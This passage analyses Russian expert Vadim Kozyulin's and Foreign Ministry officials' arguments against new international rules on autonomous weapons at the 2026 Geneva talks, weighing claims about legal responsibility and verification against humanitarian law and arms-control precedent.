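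Kozyulin's explanation was close to the milder one. He told Lenta.ru that Russia and the United States had been trying to remove value judgements from the text and bring it into line with existing humanitarian law. In his view, some of the experts had diluted it with provisions on human rights and ethics. "Of course we value human dignity," he said, but he asked how anyone could turn that into specific treaty provisions. He added that some "superficial" experts hindered more than they helped.

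This fits the clause on ethical norms but not the other deletions. Engineers can test whether a system is reliable, and a requirement that a person check a target is procedural. Such requirements may be too vague or too strict, but they aren't value judgements. Dignity is also less foreign to the law than he implied. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid "outrages upon personal dignity", and international courts have convicted people of them. Kozyulin himself had relied in 2018 on the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity.

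### Responsibility and verification

The first of his two arguments against new rules is that existing law already assigns responsibility. He told Lenta.ru that using AI does not release the individual, the command or the state from humanitarian law. He argued that no weapon is "responsibility-free", because people and state bodies decide to develop, deploy and use these systems, and that individuals who commit war crimes with AI can already be punished under existing law. He said that Russia and the United States agreed on this and that both regarded states as the main regulators of the technology. He also told Lenta.ru that the people who wrote the norms of international humanitarian law "were very clever" and had foreseen everything.

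The argument works better for states than for individuals. Under Additional Protocol I, a state answers for all the acts of its armed forces, whether or not anyone intended the harm. To convict a person of a war crime, however, a court normally has to find that the accused meant to cause the harm or knowingly took the risk. In the ambulance example from Kozyulin's 2018 article, there may be nobody to convict if the officer who launched the drone had good reason to trust it. Even Rossiyskaya Gazeta ended its article by reminding readers that full machine autonomy blurs legal and individual responsibility for war crimes. Kozyulin's 2018 warning about commanders left with one button to press raises a further difficulty, because the law can hold such a commander responsible without giving him time to examine what he is approving. The deleted condition on checking targets concerned what happens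 before an attack, while liability for war crimes matters mostly afterwards.

His second argument is about verification. He told Lenta.ru that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable but that checking compliance was technically "practically impossible". The most advanced work may be secret. The technology has a huge number of users, spreads quickly and often has both civilian and military uses, and manufacturers can build it into many kinds of equipment. He also gave weight to the Pentagon's position, saying the American military understood how hard AI was to control.

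He concluded that an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was unlikely, and the state broadcaster RT repeated the comment the same day. The IAEA checks that governments don't divert nuclear material from civilian programmes to weapons. Its inspectors can do this because uranium and plutonium are scarce physical substances that they can weigh, seal and film. Autonomy is mostly software, so two physically identical drones may differ only in whether the program waits for an operator's approval before firing, and a technician could change that after the inspectors had left. Some researchers propose an agency that would monitor the advanced chips and large data centres needed to train the most powerful AI models. That is closer to the IAEA's work, but it would not help much with weapons, because a drone can pick out a target with a small, cheap processor.

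Kozyulin has a strong argument here, but his conclusion is too broad. Governments have sometimes banned weapons without providing for inspections, with mixed results. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. But the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and no army is known to have used such lasers as a regular weapon. The humanitarian law that Kozyulin prefers has the same weakness. Article 36 leaves governments to check themselves, and nobody can inspect in advance whether an officer will judge civilian harm correctly. If rules are worthless without verification, that applies to the existing ones too. Moreover, his objection is to a total ban, whereas the passages removed in Geneva would have regulated how armies use these weapons.

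Kozyulin did not rule out an agreement on military AI, but according to Lenta.ru's main article, he expected any agreement to be largely a framework of general principles with few detailed obligations. In 2016 he had complained that Washington was ready to accept a rule against machines firing without a human decision, but he now presented the two governments as allies on the question.

### The Foreign Ministry's position

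Two Foreign Ministry officials made similar statements in the following weeks. Oleg Postnikov, who heads its department for nonproliferation and arms control, said that Russia did not support efforts by "radically minded states" to secure an immediate ban. Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026) reports his view that international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and already restricts them in many ways. Like Kozyulin, he noted that Washington also rejected new limits. Kommersant adds that the September session had adopted a legally non-binding report with agreed basic concepts on the definition and use of such weapons. The disputed passages were therefore not about to become law, although agreed wording of this kind often becomes the starting point for a treaty.

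On 16 November, as the convention's review conference opened in Geneva, Postnikov's deputy Konstantin Vorontsov said that Russia did not think it was time for restrictions or prohibitions beyond existing law. He saw no need to revise or adapt that law for autonomous weapons. RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) summarises this by saying that Russia considers new limits premature, the word Russia used in 2016 about setting up the expert group. Vorontsov wanted the talks to continue and hoped the group would get a new mandate, balanced enough to reflect every party's position.

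Kozyulin and the ministry agree almost completely on the law. He spoke two weeks before Postnikov, but Russia's position was already years old, so the order of their statements is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Kozyulin differs in his argument about verification, which does not appear in either official's reported remarks. Vorontsov objected to new limits "at the moment", which leaves Russia free to change its position. Kozyulin's objection is harder to drop later, because autonomous software will probably be more widespread in ten years and no easier to inspect.

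Many governments disagreed with both. By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. At the end, the convention's 128 parties agreed to keep talking until 2028, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes this outcome to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States.
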